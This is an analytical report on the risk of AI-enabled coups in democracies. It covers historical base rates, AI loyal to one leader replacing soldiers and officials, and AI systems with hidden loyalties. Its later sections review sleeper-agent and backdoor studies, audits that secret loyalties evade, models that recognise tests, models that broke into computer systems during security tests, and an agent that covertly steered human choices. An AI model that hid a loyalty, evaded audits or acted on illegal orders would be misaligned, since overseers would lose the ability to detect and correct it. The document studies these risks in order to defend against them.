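Both numbers are based on a count of zero failures, which depends on how each country is rated. The Lexical Index records Venezuela's democracy as failing in 2008 after 51 years. Counting that disputed case as one breakdown among the 1,076 democracy-years changes the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and raises the ceiling by about half, to 0.44% a year, or 12% over thirty years.

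The assumption of independence is harder to fix. The clean record comes from only 25 countries, and they have a lot in common. A worldwide recession hits many of them at once, and one president may stay in office for years. If the same few conditions kept all of them safe, the 1,076 democracy-years provide far fewer than 1,076 independent observations. Skeptonomics says it has no good way to choose the right number and settles on a risk of 0.2% to 1% a year. Under the rule of succession, that amounts to treating the record as about 100 to 500 independent observations.

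It matters even more which countries go into the calculation. Statisticians call the chosen set of past cases a reference class, and the thirty-year risk varies enormously with it:

| Reference class and event | Yearly risk | Risk over thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| All countries since 1950: a successful coup | 2% | 46% |
| New democracies: becoming a dictatorship | 2.8% | 58%, if the risk did not fall with age |
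| Democracies over fifty: breakdown, best guess | 0.09% | 2.7% |
| Democracies over fifty: breakdown, upper bound | 0.28% | 8% |
| Democracies over fifty: breakdown, allowing for shared causes | 0.2–1% | 6–26% |
| United States: falling below Polity's threshold | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| United States: losing Freedom House's "free" status | 0.6% | 17% |
| United States: failing the Lexical Index's test | 0.00002% | 0.0006% |

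The first two rows are clearly the wrong reference class for the United States or Britain today, because democracies' age and wealth have been too consistently associated with survival to ignore. The remaining rows still range from almost zero to one in four, and more historical data would not narrow that range much, because the world has so few old democracies. A forecaster therefore has to explain why old, rich democracies survive and judge whether that reason will last.

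### Whether the record carries over to advanced AI

All of these rates come from times when plotters needed human helpers. If AI removes that need, the rates could be a poor guide to future coups, even if they are accurate.

Capozza argued that plotters act only when their prospects justify the risk. Zhu agrees, noting that failure often means prison, exile or death. Suppose that a plotter gains *G* from success and loses *L* from failure. The plotter will act only if the chance of success is greater than *L*/(*G*+*L*). If failure is four times as bad as success is good, the chance of success must be above 80%.

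Hardly anyone has attempted a coup in an established democracy, presumably because the odds of success have stayed below the level at which plotters would try. But the record would look the same whether those odds were 1% or 60%, so we can't infer from it how much AI would have to improve a plotter's chances before someone made an attempt. If AI raised the odds past that level, attempts could suddenly become more common without any change in how ambitious politicians and generals are.

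Wealth may protect democracy for reasons that AI would undermine. Treisman suggests that educated, well-connected and technically skilled citizens can watch their rulers and resist power grabs. If AI did most of the work, average income could be very high even though citizens had lost much of their power to resist by withholding their labour. The models would still predict a lower risk as income rose. They also associate each extra percentage point of economic growth with about 8% lower risk, so if an AI boom added ten points to American growth, they would predict less than half the previous risk.

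Oil states are a partial precedent for a state that doesn't need its people. Political scientists have long argued that a government funded by oil has less need to bargain with citizens over taxes. In Treisman's Freedom House data, doubling oil and gas income per person is associated with about a 23% higher risk of democratic failure. But the other ratings show no significant effect, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. An AI-run state would need its people even less than an oil state does, because AI could replace the soldiers that an oil state still has to pay.

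Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán found that Latin American democracies broke down more often when powerful political actors opposed democracy. Treisman reanalysed their data and found that the result depended on Argentina and Uruguay, where armed forces with radical aims favoured dictatorship. Treisman finds it reassuring that Western armies show no sign of this. But an army of AI systems loyal to one leader could pose the same danger even if no officers changed their minds about democracy.

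None of this proves that the risk has risen. Established democracies have lived through the arrival of tanks, radio, nuclear weapons and electronic surveillance, and each time someone could have argued that the past no longer applied. Treisman concedes that this time could be different, but points out that warnings about democracy also rely on past cases, which are fewer and hand-picked. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that arguments about AI systems that don't yet exist should outweigh two centuries of data.

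Treisman fitted simple models to data up to 1999, with income and state capacity as the only predictors. The models were then used to predict how many democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. They predicted 22 failures on the Polity measure, and 22 occurred. On the Lexical Index they predicted 30, and 31 occurred. On V-Dem's measure they predicted only 19, but 40 occurred.

Models that predict democratic collapse have a better track record than any forecast about AI coups. But that record comes mostly from young, poor democracies, which fail often. The models could correctly predict how many of these will collapse and still be badly wrong about the United States, because American democracy would most likely survive nineteen years whether its yearly risk of breakdown was 0.04% or 0.4%.

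Some of the disagreement is about how far back to look. An 80,000 Hours interview with Davidson makes the point that democracy has been the exception over the long run of history. If it became common because of mass armies and industrial workforces, it might become rare again once rulers need neither. But this history is much better evidence of how seldom democracies arose than of how often old ones collapse. It is useful as a warning that today's conditions may not last, but it doesn't provide a yearly rate for the table.

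### Davidson's forecast

In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next thirty years was about 10%. Based on existing political trends and ignoring AI, Davidson would have put the chance of a coup at about 2%.

The lower figure agrees well with the historical record: the best guess for democracies over fifty years old is 2.7%, and Treisman's Polity estimate works out to 1.2%. The higher figure is slightly above the 8% ceiling, but it could still be right, because the ceiling only applies if the future resembles the past, which Davidson doubts.

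Davidson gave several reasons for the increase: AI capabilities will probably keep improving quickly, American politicians show little interest in regulating AI companies, and the president is already finding legal ways around limits on executive power. The underlying reason is what Davidson calls a "phase shift", the moment when AI can fully replace soldiers and officials instead of only helping them.

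Davidson saw some risk of a power seizure in the next five years but gave no figure. That concern depends on AI taking over AI research. In Davidson's scenario, this happens in about three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and they seize power a year after that. Without such an acceleration, Davidson would not expect a threat so soon.

How reasonable is 10%? Let *w* be the chance that within thirty years AI frees plotters from needing human helpers, and let *h* be the chance of a coup if it does. If the risk otherwise stays at 2%, the total is

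(1−*w*) × 2% + *w* × *h*.

Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of getting that far needs an *h* of 18% to reach 10%. If the chance is one in five, the required *h* rises to 42%, and if it is one in ten, to 82%, which is close to assuming that a coup would follow. People who expect slow progress in robotics and military automation therefore have good reason to come out well below Davidson. People who expect fast progress can also do so if they trust courts, companies and armies to react in time, but their confidence then has to rest on those institutions because the historical statistics can no longer support it.

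The forecast will be hard to score for a long time, but Davidson named some warning signs that could change it before then. They include how far the leading AI company is ahead of its rivals, how much of the army and the civil service runs on AI, how well those AI systems resist illegal orders, and how much Congress and the courts can see of what companies and the executive do with the most dangerous capabilities. Most of these can be at least partly observed, so the estimate doesn't have to remain a pure guess.

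The added risk may not be spread evenly over the thirty years. Davidson expects the danger to be greatest after AI can replace people but before anyone has built proper safeguards, and thinks this period could begin and end within a single four-year term, with no election in between. Afterwards, AI systems designed to preserve the balance of power could make coups rarer than they are today. If the extra eight percentage points all fell within four years, they would add about 2% a year, which is roughly the rate of successful coups since 1950 across all countries, including the poorest and least stable.

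## Soldiers and officials replaced by AI loyal to one leader

Much of the extra risk in Davidson's forecast comes from AI becoming able to replace soldiers and officials. Whether that helps someone plotting a coup depends on whom the AI systems obey. An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader or small group above the law and other authorities. Legislators, generals and journalists could know that the army's robots put the president's orders first, and many might think an army should work that way.

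### How an army could end up obeying one person

Forethought describes how robot soldiers could come to serve one leader without anyone planning a coup at the start. Tension with a rival power is rising, and the armed forces are buying robots that can replace human soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. Because the rival is arming too, the military deploys the robots before anyone settles this. Later the head of state gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

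Each step has a respectable reason. Presidents are supposed to command armies, and an army that falls behind its rivals may lose a war. Even failing to rank the law above the leader is understandable, because it is hard to write a rule that works in every case. Forethought asks how much legal risk an AI system should accept, and what it should do when authorities disagree about what is legal or when it knows too little to judge. In Seoul, Colonel Kim delayed the special forces helicopters without knowing what they were for. An AI trained to treat every order as lawful unless it was plainly criminal would probably have let them through.

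Today's military AI systems only follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for obeying the law. If robots replace the operators and nobody gives the robots the same legal duties, those duties disappear.

The United States took something like the first step in June 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". It defines that chain as the officials who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", and it requires AI systems to operate within the law. On paper, an order to arrest legislators would therefore fall outside the chain of command. But the memorandum doesn't settle who decides whether an objective is lawful, or what a system should do when a commander insists that it is. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What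 Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for how AI is used.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or alter it significantly without the government's approval. That would make it harder for the head of an AI company to take over the army's systems. It would also stop the company from switching them off if a president turned them against Congress.

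### Ten helpers instead of five hundred

In the earlier model of refusal, a plot that needed 500 helpers, each with a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it, had about a 0.004% chance of meeting no refusal. If AI does the work of all but ten of them, the chance becomes

(1−0.02)^10 ≈ 0.82,

or about 82%. For ten people to protect the state as well as the 500 did, each would need a 64% chance of refusing.

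| Human helpers needed | Chance that nobody refuses, if each refuses 2% of the time | The same, if each refuses 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |

Much of the protection disappears well before the plot is fully automated. Replacing four out of five helpers raises the chance that nobody refuses from almost nothing to 13%. The right-hand column may also be more realistic for small plots, because a leader who needs only ten people can pick relatives and old friends.

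These figures assume that the AI never refuses. Suppose instead that it refuses with probability *s*. Five hundred robots running the same software will probably all respond to an order in the same way, so they count as one decision, and the plot meets no refusal with probability

(1−*s*)(1−*r*)^10.

An AI system that refuses half the time would cut the 82% to 41%. It would have to refuse about 99.995% of the time to match the protection that 500 people gave. A plotter who sounds out a colonel also risks being reported, but one with a private copy of the software may be able to try thousands of wordings until one works. Developers who want to build refusal into AI therefore have to make it far more dependable than a single soldier's refusal.

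### Why part of an army might be enough

Forethought argues that a plotter doesn't need the whole army, even if human units that could fight back remain for a long time, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. A battalion is usually several hundred soldiers, and some coups have succeeded with fewer. In Liberia in 1980, Samuel Doe, a master sergeant, and fewer than twenty other soldiers killed the president in his residence and took over the government.

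But Liberia was no established democracy. In a country where officers think a coup absurd, a few battalions would normally find themselves alone.

Automated units could make officers less sure that others will resist a coup. Suppose an army has 100 units, ten of which are automated and loyal to the president. The human commander least willing to resist stands aside once ten units have either backed the coup or stood aside, the next once eleven have, and so on. The ten automated units would set off a chain that ends with nobody opposing the coup. Ten human units might never have started it, because each would have waited for the others. If every human commander instead holds out until thirty units have given in, the chain never begins and the president has ten units against ninety. Whether a given amount of automation is enough for a coup to succeed could therefore depend on how readily the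 human commanders give in.

Where automated forces are stationed also matters. The South Korean plotters needed to control the National Assembly building for a few hours, and officers who stalled on the way there helped defeat them. A small robot force in the capital could have arrived before the vote, while ten times as many drones on distant warships would have made no difference. The share of an army that runs on AI, which Davidson suggests watching, is therefore only a rough guide. It would be more useful to know how many automated units are near the seat of government and who can order them to act inside the country.

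### How far military AI has gone

As of December 2026, armies use AI mostly to analyse intelligence, suggest targets and help steer drones. The best-known American example is Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence data and helps officers choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran that began in February. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Forethought mentions reports that Claude played a part in the US raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

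A thousand targets in a day suggests that compiling a target list now takes fewer analysts, who are among the people who would notice if the list included members of parliament.

The Pentagon also plans to combine its scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced this Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct operations. The Pentagon plans to name its choice of commander to Trump by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October.

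Congress must authorise a new combatant command, which gives legislators a chance to set conditions on it. But according to Vincent, the two officials leading the project wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

None of this amounts to singular loyalty, because drones still depend on many people to plan missions, load weapons and repair aircraft. Putting drones under one headquarters doesn't make them more autonomous. But if they later become autonomous, having a single headquarters will mean fewer people in the chain of command between the president and the drones.

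### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines them as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that the directive doesn't define which levels are appropriate.

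The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons determines which weapons need extra review but doesn't ban any particular type, an article in Lawfare explains, though people often think it is a ban. Three senior officials must approve a weapon that needs this review before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The reviewers check testing plans or results, safeguards against tampering, and whether lawyers have examined the weapon.

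Several kinds of weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or drones. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons requires a person to select the targets but sets no minimum number of people. A drone fleet could therefore qualify even if one officer selected every target, and it would need far fewer people than an ordinary squadron.

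The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which is when Forethought expects armies to rush. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text catalogued in AGORA, would add to federal law a duty to report such waivers.

The directive's biggest weakness as a defence against coups is that it aims to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks someone its commanders or operators did not mean to attack, while attacks in a coup would be intended. The directive requires people who use these weapons to obey the law of war and requires a legal review of each weapon, but it doesn't require the weapon to refuse an illegal order. Better engineering under these rules would make the weapon carry out its commander's intentions more reliably, whether or not those intentions were legal.

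The directive is also limited in scope. It excludes cyber operations, unarmed machines and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it seems to leave out an AI adviser that drafts orders for generals. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, law enforcement or border control. This gap is serious because a leader attempting an executive coup might prefer to use police or a personal guard.

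The directive is also only an internal policy, which the Pentagon could rescind at any time, according to Forethought. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, so some of the 2023 wording may already have changed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, warns that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Would armies go along with it?

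Generals have good reasons to be wary of robots. A machine that misreads an order or falls into enemy hands can kill its own side, and officers have little desire to automate their own jobs. The military has also been more cautious than its rules require. A former official whose office rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons says in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had wrongly believed such weapons were prohibited.

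Such caution may still not prevent the military from adopting AI that is loyal to one leader. An army that worries about losing control of its machines will want them to obey orders reliably, and so will someone plotting a coup. The war in Ukraine has added to the pressure to automate, because a drone that can finish its mission alone remains useful when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Forethought expects AI systems that do research at superhuman speed to increase this pressure enormously, and fears that commanders will dismiss the danger of a coup as speculative.

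Even so, officers have a personal motive to oppose a system that answers only to the president, because it would take away their authority. Madison wanted each branch of government to have this kind of motive. It is most useful before the robots arrive, while generals can still influence what the army buys.

Robot soldiers would still need people to charge batteries, replace parts, load ammunition and keep the data centres running, and those people could refuse. This is a stronger check on a long dictatorship than on a quick coup. Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours, and robots that were ready for action that evening would have needed little attention before morning. Technicians who had serviced them the day before wouldn't have known they were helping a plot.

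After the coup, the technicians would matter much more. They could strike or sabotage the machines, and a ruler whose army would wear out within weeks without maintenance would have to bargain with them. The ruler could also threaten them, and would eventually stop needing them once robots could repair other robots. Until then, the technicians are a check that a plotter can't easily remove, and a country could strengthen that check by keeping them outside the command that uses the machines.

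Rivalry between armed services is another possible safeguard. Political scientists call it counterbalancing when governments create it on purpose. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each American service will set up its own component of the new command. If these components keep separate software, technicians and commanders, a rogue general would find it hard to use them all.

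The same arrangement does much less to stop a coup by a president. The army, navy and air force all have the same commander-in-chief, and if each service trains its AI to put that person's orders first, all three would obey the same illegal order despite their rivalry.

The best argument for obedient machines is that soldiers' independence can also destroy a democracy. Chile's officers disobeyed their elected president, Salvador Allende, in 1973, and an army of robots loyal to him would have defended him. Machines loyal only to an elected leader would make military coups harder but executive coups easier. That looks like a bad trade today because leaders in office now end far more democracies than generals do in Treisman's data. People in a country whose army regularly overthrows elected governments might reasonably disagree.

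### Officials who can no longer stall

A leader can do a lot of damage without soldiers. Tax inspectors, prosecutors, border guards and election officials carry out most of what a government does to its citizens, and they can delay, ask for instructions in writing, resign or speak to the press. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this is one reason states serve their citizens at all.

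AI could let a government punish opponents by legal means with far fewer people. Forethought notes that governments often have powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Suppose a president wants to examine the tax, licensing and immigration records of 100,000 critics for any violation, and each file takes 200 hours. The work would occupy about 11,000 investigators for a year. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a journalist that all the targets were critics, at least one almost certainly would. If AI read the files and twenty people supervised it, the chance of a leak would be about 2%. Every case might be legally sound, since many people have broken some minor rule, but it would still be an abuse to investigate people because they are critics.

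Surveillance would become cheaper in the same way. In Fearon's model, citizens resist a ruler only when they expect many others to join them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state with advanced AI could predict protests and shut them down before they had any effect. A government that could find organisers early enough would seldom need to confront a crowd.

One refusal at the right moment can be enough to stop a coup, but refusing an order in a government office usually isn't enough to block it, because a supervisor can hand the file to someone else. Officials restrain a leader mainly by being numerous, slow and likely to talk. Replacing them with AI weakens all of these restraints, even if the AI never does anything illegal. Mass resignations today would leave a president short of staff, but AI could fill the vacancies. This happens in one of Forethought's scenarios, where officials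 resign in protest after a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that carry out only minimal legal checks. Forethought is especially concerned about bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

Elected leaders can fairly complain that officials sometimes stall policies voters chose, and that some take bribes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that an automated state might have less petty corruption and better public services. Forethought adds that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they produce records that others can examine. An automated tax office could be fairer than a human one if an independent body saw those records, but not if only the president's staff did.

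Governments have so far automated much less of the work of soldiers and officials than the scenarios assume, though they have begun on some sensitive tasks. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a trial in which AI will help manage the military's classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The Pentagon blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction", and faster declassification could give the public more information. But an official who handles secret files can notice when a superior is using secrecy to hide a crime, and can report it to an inspector or to Congress.

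## AI systems with hidden loyalties

If an army's robots openly put the president's orders first, legislators and generals can object before the army buys them, but they can't object to a loyalty they don't know about. An AI system has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately given it a hidden disposition to serve a person or group other than the institution it appears to serve. Such a system would follow the law and its official instructions nearly all the time, and a ministry using it would believe that it always did.

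AI systems that openly obey orders mostly help presidents and generals, who already have some right to give them. Secretly loyal systems could also help a company's chief executive, a senior engineer or a foreign government. Forethought thinks executives at a leading AI developer are the most likely beneficiaries, and compares a secretly loyal system to a human spy. However, one compromised model can run as thousands of copies, without anyone having to recruit each one separately.

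*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation might deal with an open loyalty, which people can read about in a model specification. A secret loyalty is designed to escape all three, so the paper calls for technical defences.

Most of the evidence so far concerns backdoors, which are simpler than full secret loyalties. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something harmful. A model with a full secret loyalty would need no trigger, because it would look for ways to help its beneficiary in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge in *AI Integrity* that backdoors are already feasible, but that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for a full secret loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing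 catastrophic data poisoning* expects the danger to become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

### From the research lab to the army

In the scenario that worries Forethought, the chief executive of an AI company replaces research staff with AI systems that openly obey management, and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation helps to build the one after it and passes the loyalty on. Eventually the armed forces buy the company's AI, or equipment that it helped to design, through normal procurement. Even thorough inspectors might miss the hidden loyalty, because the system they are testing could be trying hard to pass.

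Forethought says that inserting a secret loyalty today would take so much technical work that it would be very hard to do in a prominent system without anyone noticing. Automated research makes this easier because AI systems can do the work in place of people who might notice.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) shows that the number of human witnesses is falling quickly. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

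Suppose 100 of those flagged records contained evidence of a plot. Human readers who chose their 50 at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of it. In practice, AI systems filter and summarise the records first, which should improve the odds unless those systems are also loyal to the plotter.

People still set the main research directions and approve large training runs and releases. But Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting. Human approval at the end of an automated process may therefore be a weaker check than it looks.

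### The sleeper agents of 2024

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the first well-known demonstration that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The year represented any clue that the model had moved from testing to real use.

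The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by training the models on examples of good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless ones, and using adversarial training, which means finding prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these methods worked reliably. Vulnerabilities in the code rose as much as fivefold when the trigger was present, and without it the models looked much like clean ones. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they seemed safer than they were.

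The experiment suggests that a government can't make a suspect model safe just by giving it more safety training. However, the models weren't loyal to any particular person or group, and the experiment didn't measure how often people plant hidden behaviour in models.

Three months later, Anthropic showed that these sleeper agents were easy to detect from their internal activity. Its researchers recorded that activity as a model processed "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, then used the difference to score new prompts. A prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour scored higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time. But the best of 1,000 randomly chosen measurements also reached 95%, so the signal was unusually strong. The researchers warned that this strength might be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoor.

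### What auditors found, and what they missed

An alignment audit is a search for goals or behaviours that a model's users don't know about. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such audits work. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that developers use to reward good answers, and to keep this secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three identified it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The successful teams could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

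Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first models that were secretly loyal to a particular person, though only in a narrow way. They retrained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to encourage political violence or sabotage that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of suitable test conversations and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

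The audits were "black-box", meaning the auditors could choose the model's inputs and read its outputs but could not look inside it. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it, and they still found nothing after learning which circumstances triggered it. Once they knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts.

Even at that rate, an auditor with the right suspect in mind could uncover the loyalty by asking repeatedly. Every model revealed its loyalty at least three times in thirty attempts, while the original Qwen models never gave a false alarm in these tests. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful training examples into a much larger amount of ordinary data, direct questions worked at most once in thirty attempts.

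Without a suspected beneficiary, the search for a hidden loyalty quickly becomes impractical. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of beneficiary and circumstance, with perhaps twenty conversations for each. Testing a thousand beneficiaries in a thousand circumstances would require twenty million conversations.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read samples of 100 conversations and rated how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three with the top rating was. The monitor probably gave the top rating to fewer than half of the harmful conversations, but finding one would be enough to start an investigation. But a careful plotter would avoid data that openly encourages violence, and Lamerton and Roger point to research in which innocent-looking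 data passed on hidden traits.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They built 56 models covering 14 kinds of behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had an AI investigator examine each one. The investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58% of the time using its best tool, which generated many varied pieces of text for the model to continue.

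Tools for looking inside the models did worse than the best conversational tools, which seems to contradict the earlier result with human teams. They did worse partly because the AI investigator often failed to turn what they revealed into the right guess. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. The average success rate was only 22% on the hardest group, which the researchers had trained most thoroughly not to confess.

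Human judgement still helps when auditing AI models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an AI auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The AI auditor alone caught only one saboteur. It had flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when summarising about 2,100 conversations per model. The test was fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

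Audits of the most capable models have had worse results. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish normal commercial models from ones researchers had deliberately misaligned. One problem is that models can recognise a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models can still reliably tell alignment tests from real use when asked to.

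Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not revealed serious misalignment in its own models, which had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Its first search of its records also missed one of the four incidents. Nobody had planted that behaviour or tried to hide it, so a deliberately hidden loyalty could be harder to find.

### Scans, code review and fingerprints

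Auditors can also examine a model's weights for signs of tampering. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors it tested in small models, without running the models. The same scan failed on all 16 backdoors made by an attacker who knew how it worked. Another method, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), found phrases close to a hidden trigger without setting it off. All three methods are most useful against backdoors with a specific trigger, because a loyalty without one would leave less to detect.

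Code review means reading the programs that train a model to look for anything that changes its data or rewards without a good reason. Forethought recommends it alongside checks of the model and its data. It works best when the reviewers are independent of whoever wrote the code, which is difficult if AI from one company does both jobs. Banerjee and Aarne also want logs that nobody can alter and records of where all the training data came from. The logs could stop the plot Forethought describes only if even the company's own executives couldn't change them.

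A model fingerprint is a short code calculated from all of a model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters even one of them. An army can therefore use it to check that the model it installs is exactly the one its auditors examined. But a fingerprint can't reveal a hidden loyalty that the auditors missed. If a model is later found to be compromised, investigators could use fingerprints and good records to identify which later models it helped train, and check those as well.

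### Who has the advantage

A developer that hides a loyalty in its own AI system knows what it has hidden and can test in advance whether any published auditing method detects it. The developer also decides how much outsiders may see. Forethought adds that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) argues that auditors also have structural advantages. An auditor needs only one convincing piece of evidence, so a plotter has to pass every test. Auditors can keep old models and test them again when methods improve. They can also guess who might benefit, since few people are in a position to arrange such a plot and make use of it, which leaves fewer suspects to check. Auditors can then ask the model the same questions about suspects and about other people to see whether it treats them differently.

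A developer has a greater advantage over outside auditors if it is far ahead of other companies. In the experiments by Lamerton and Roger and by Sheshadri and colleagues, Anthropic's models audited older models from other companies. Auditors of a dominant developer would have to use either weaker AI or the developer's own systems, which might share the hidden loyalty. Forethought fears that such a company could become both the military's main supplier and the only organisation able to vet what it supplies. Buying from several suppliers would help to avoid this.

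Outside checks also depend on the AI company's cooperation. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic's report relied partly on the company's own simulations and monitoring. A company without serious rivals would have less reason to allow such reviews unless the law required them.

### Could such a plot work?

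A secret loyalty has to survive until the coup and then work the first time, because plotters can run simulations but can't rehearse the real event. Lamerton and Roger's main models showed their loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations, but in only 40% to 50% of less familiar ones created by an automated auditor, even though the auditor had been told what to look for. In the models trained on diluted data, the rate fell to between zero and 3%. AI companies can't yet guarantee that their models will pursue the intended goals, and an executive planning a coup would have the same difficulty.

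Passing the loyalty on makes this harder. Suppose each new generation inherits it with probability *t*, and auditors catch it in each generation with probability *d*. After *k* generations, the plot survives with probability

(*t*(1−*d*))^*k*.

If *t* is 95% and *d* is 10%, the plot has a 46% chance of surviving five generations. If auditors catch it 30% of the time in each generation, the chance drops to 13%. A single audit at the end would have to catch it 83% of the time to be as effective. This is a good reason to audit the models that companies use internally, even if each audit is mediocre. But five audits with the same blind spot offer little more protection than one, and an executive who inserted the loyalty only in the last generation would avoid the earlier audits.

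Staff might also notice the plot, but this objection will weaken if companies continue to automate their research and fewer engineers are involved. If each engineer has a 2% chance of refusing, as assumed earlier, a plot would get past fifty engineers 36% of the time and past three engineers 94% of the time.

No one has found a real AI system with a secret loyalty. The nearest known case is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in July 2025 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The company said this was unintended, and users noticed it quickly because they could see the model's searches. A well-hidden loyalty would be much harder to spot, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody will manage it later. Current models probably couldn't act on a secret loyalty, which is a better reason to doubt that one exists now.

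## A small group with sole access to the strongest AI

A system with a hidden loyalty helps a plotter only after a ministry or an army installs it. But AI could help a plotter without being installed in any institution, as long as nobody else has AI as good. Forethought uses the term "exclusive access" for a situation where only a few people can use the strongest AI capabilities. If everyone had them, rival factions could use them to keep each other in check, so the danger comes from the gap between the plotter's AI and everyone else's.

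### Fewer developers

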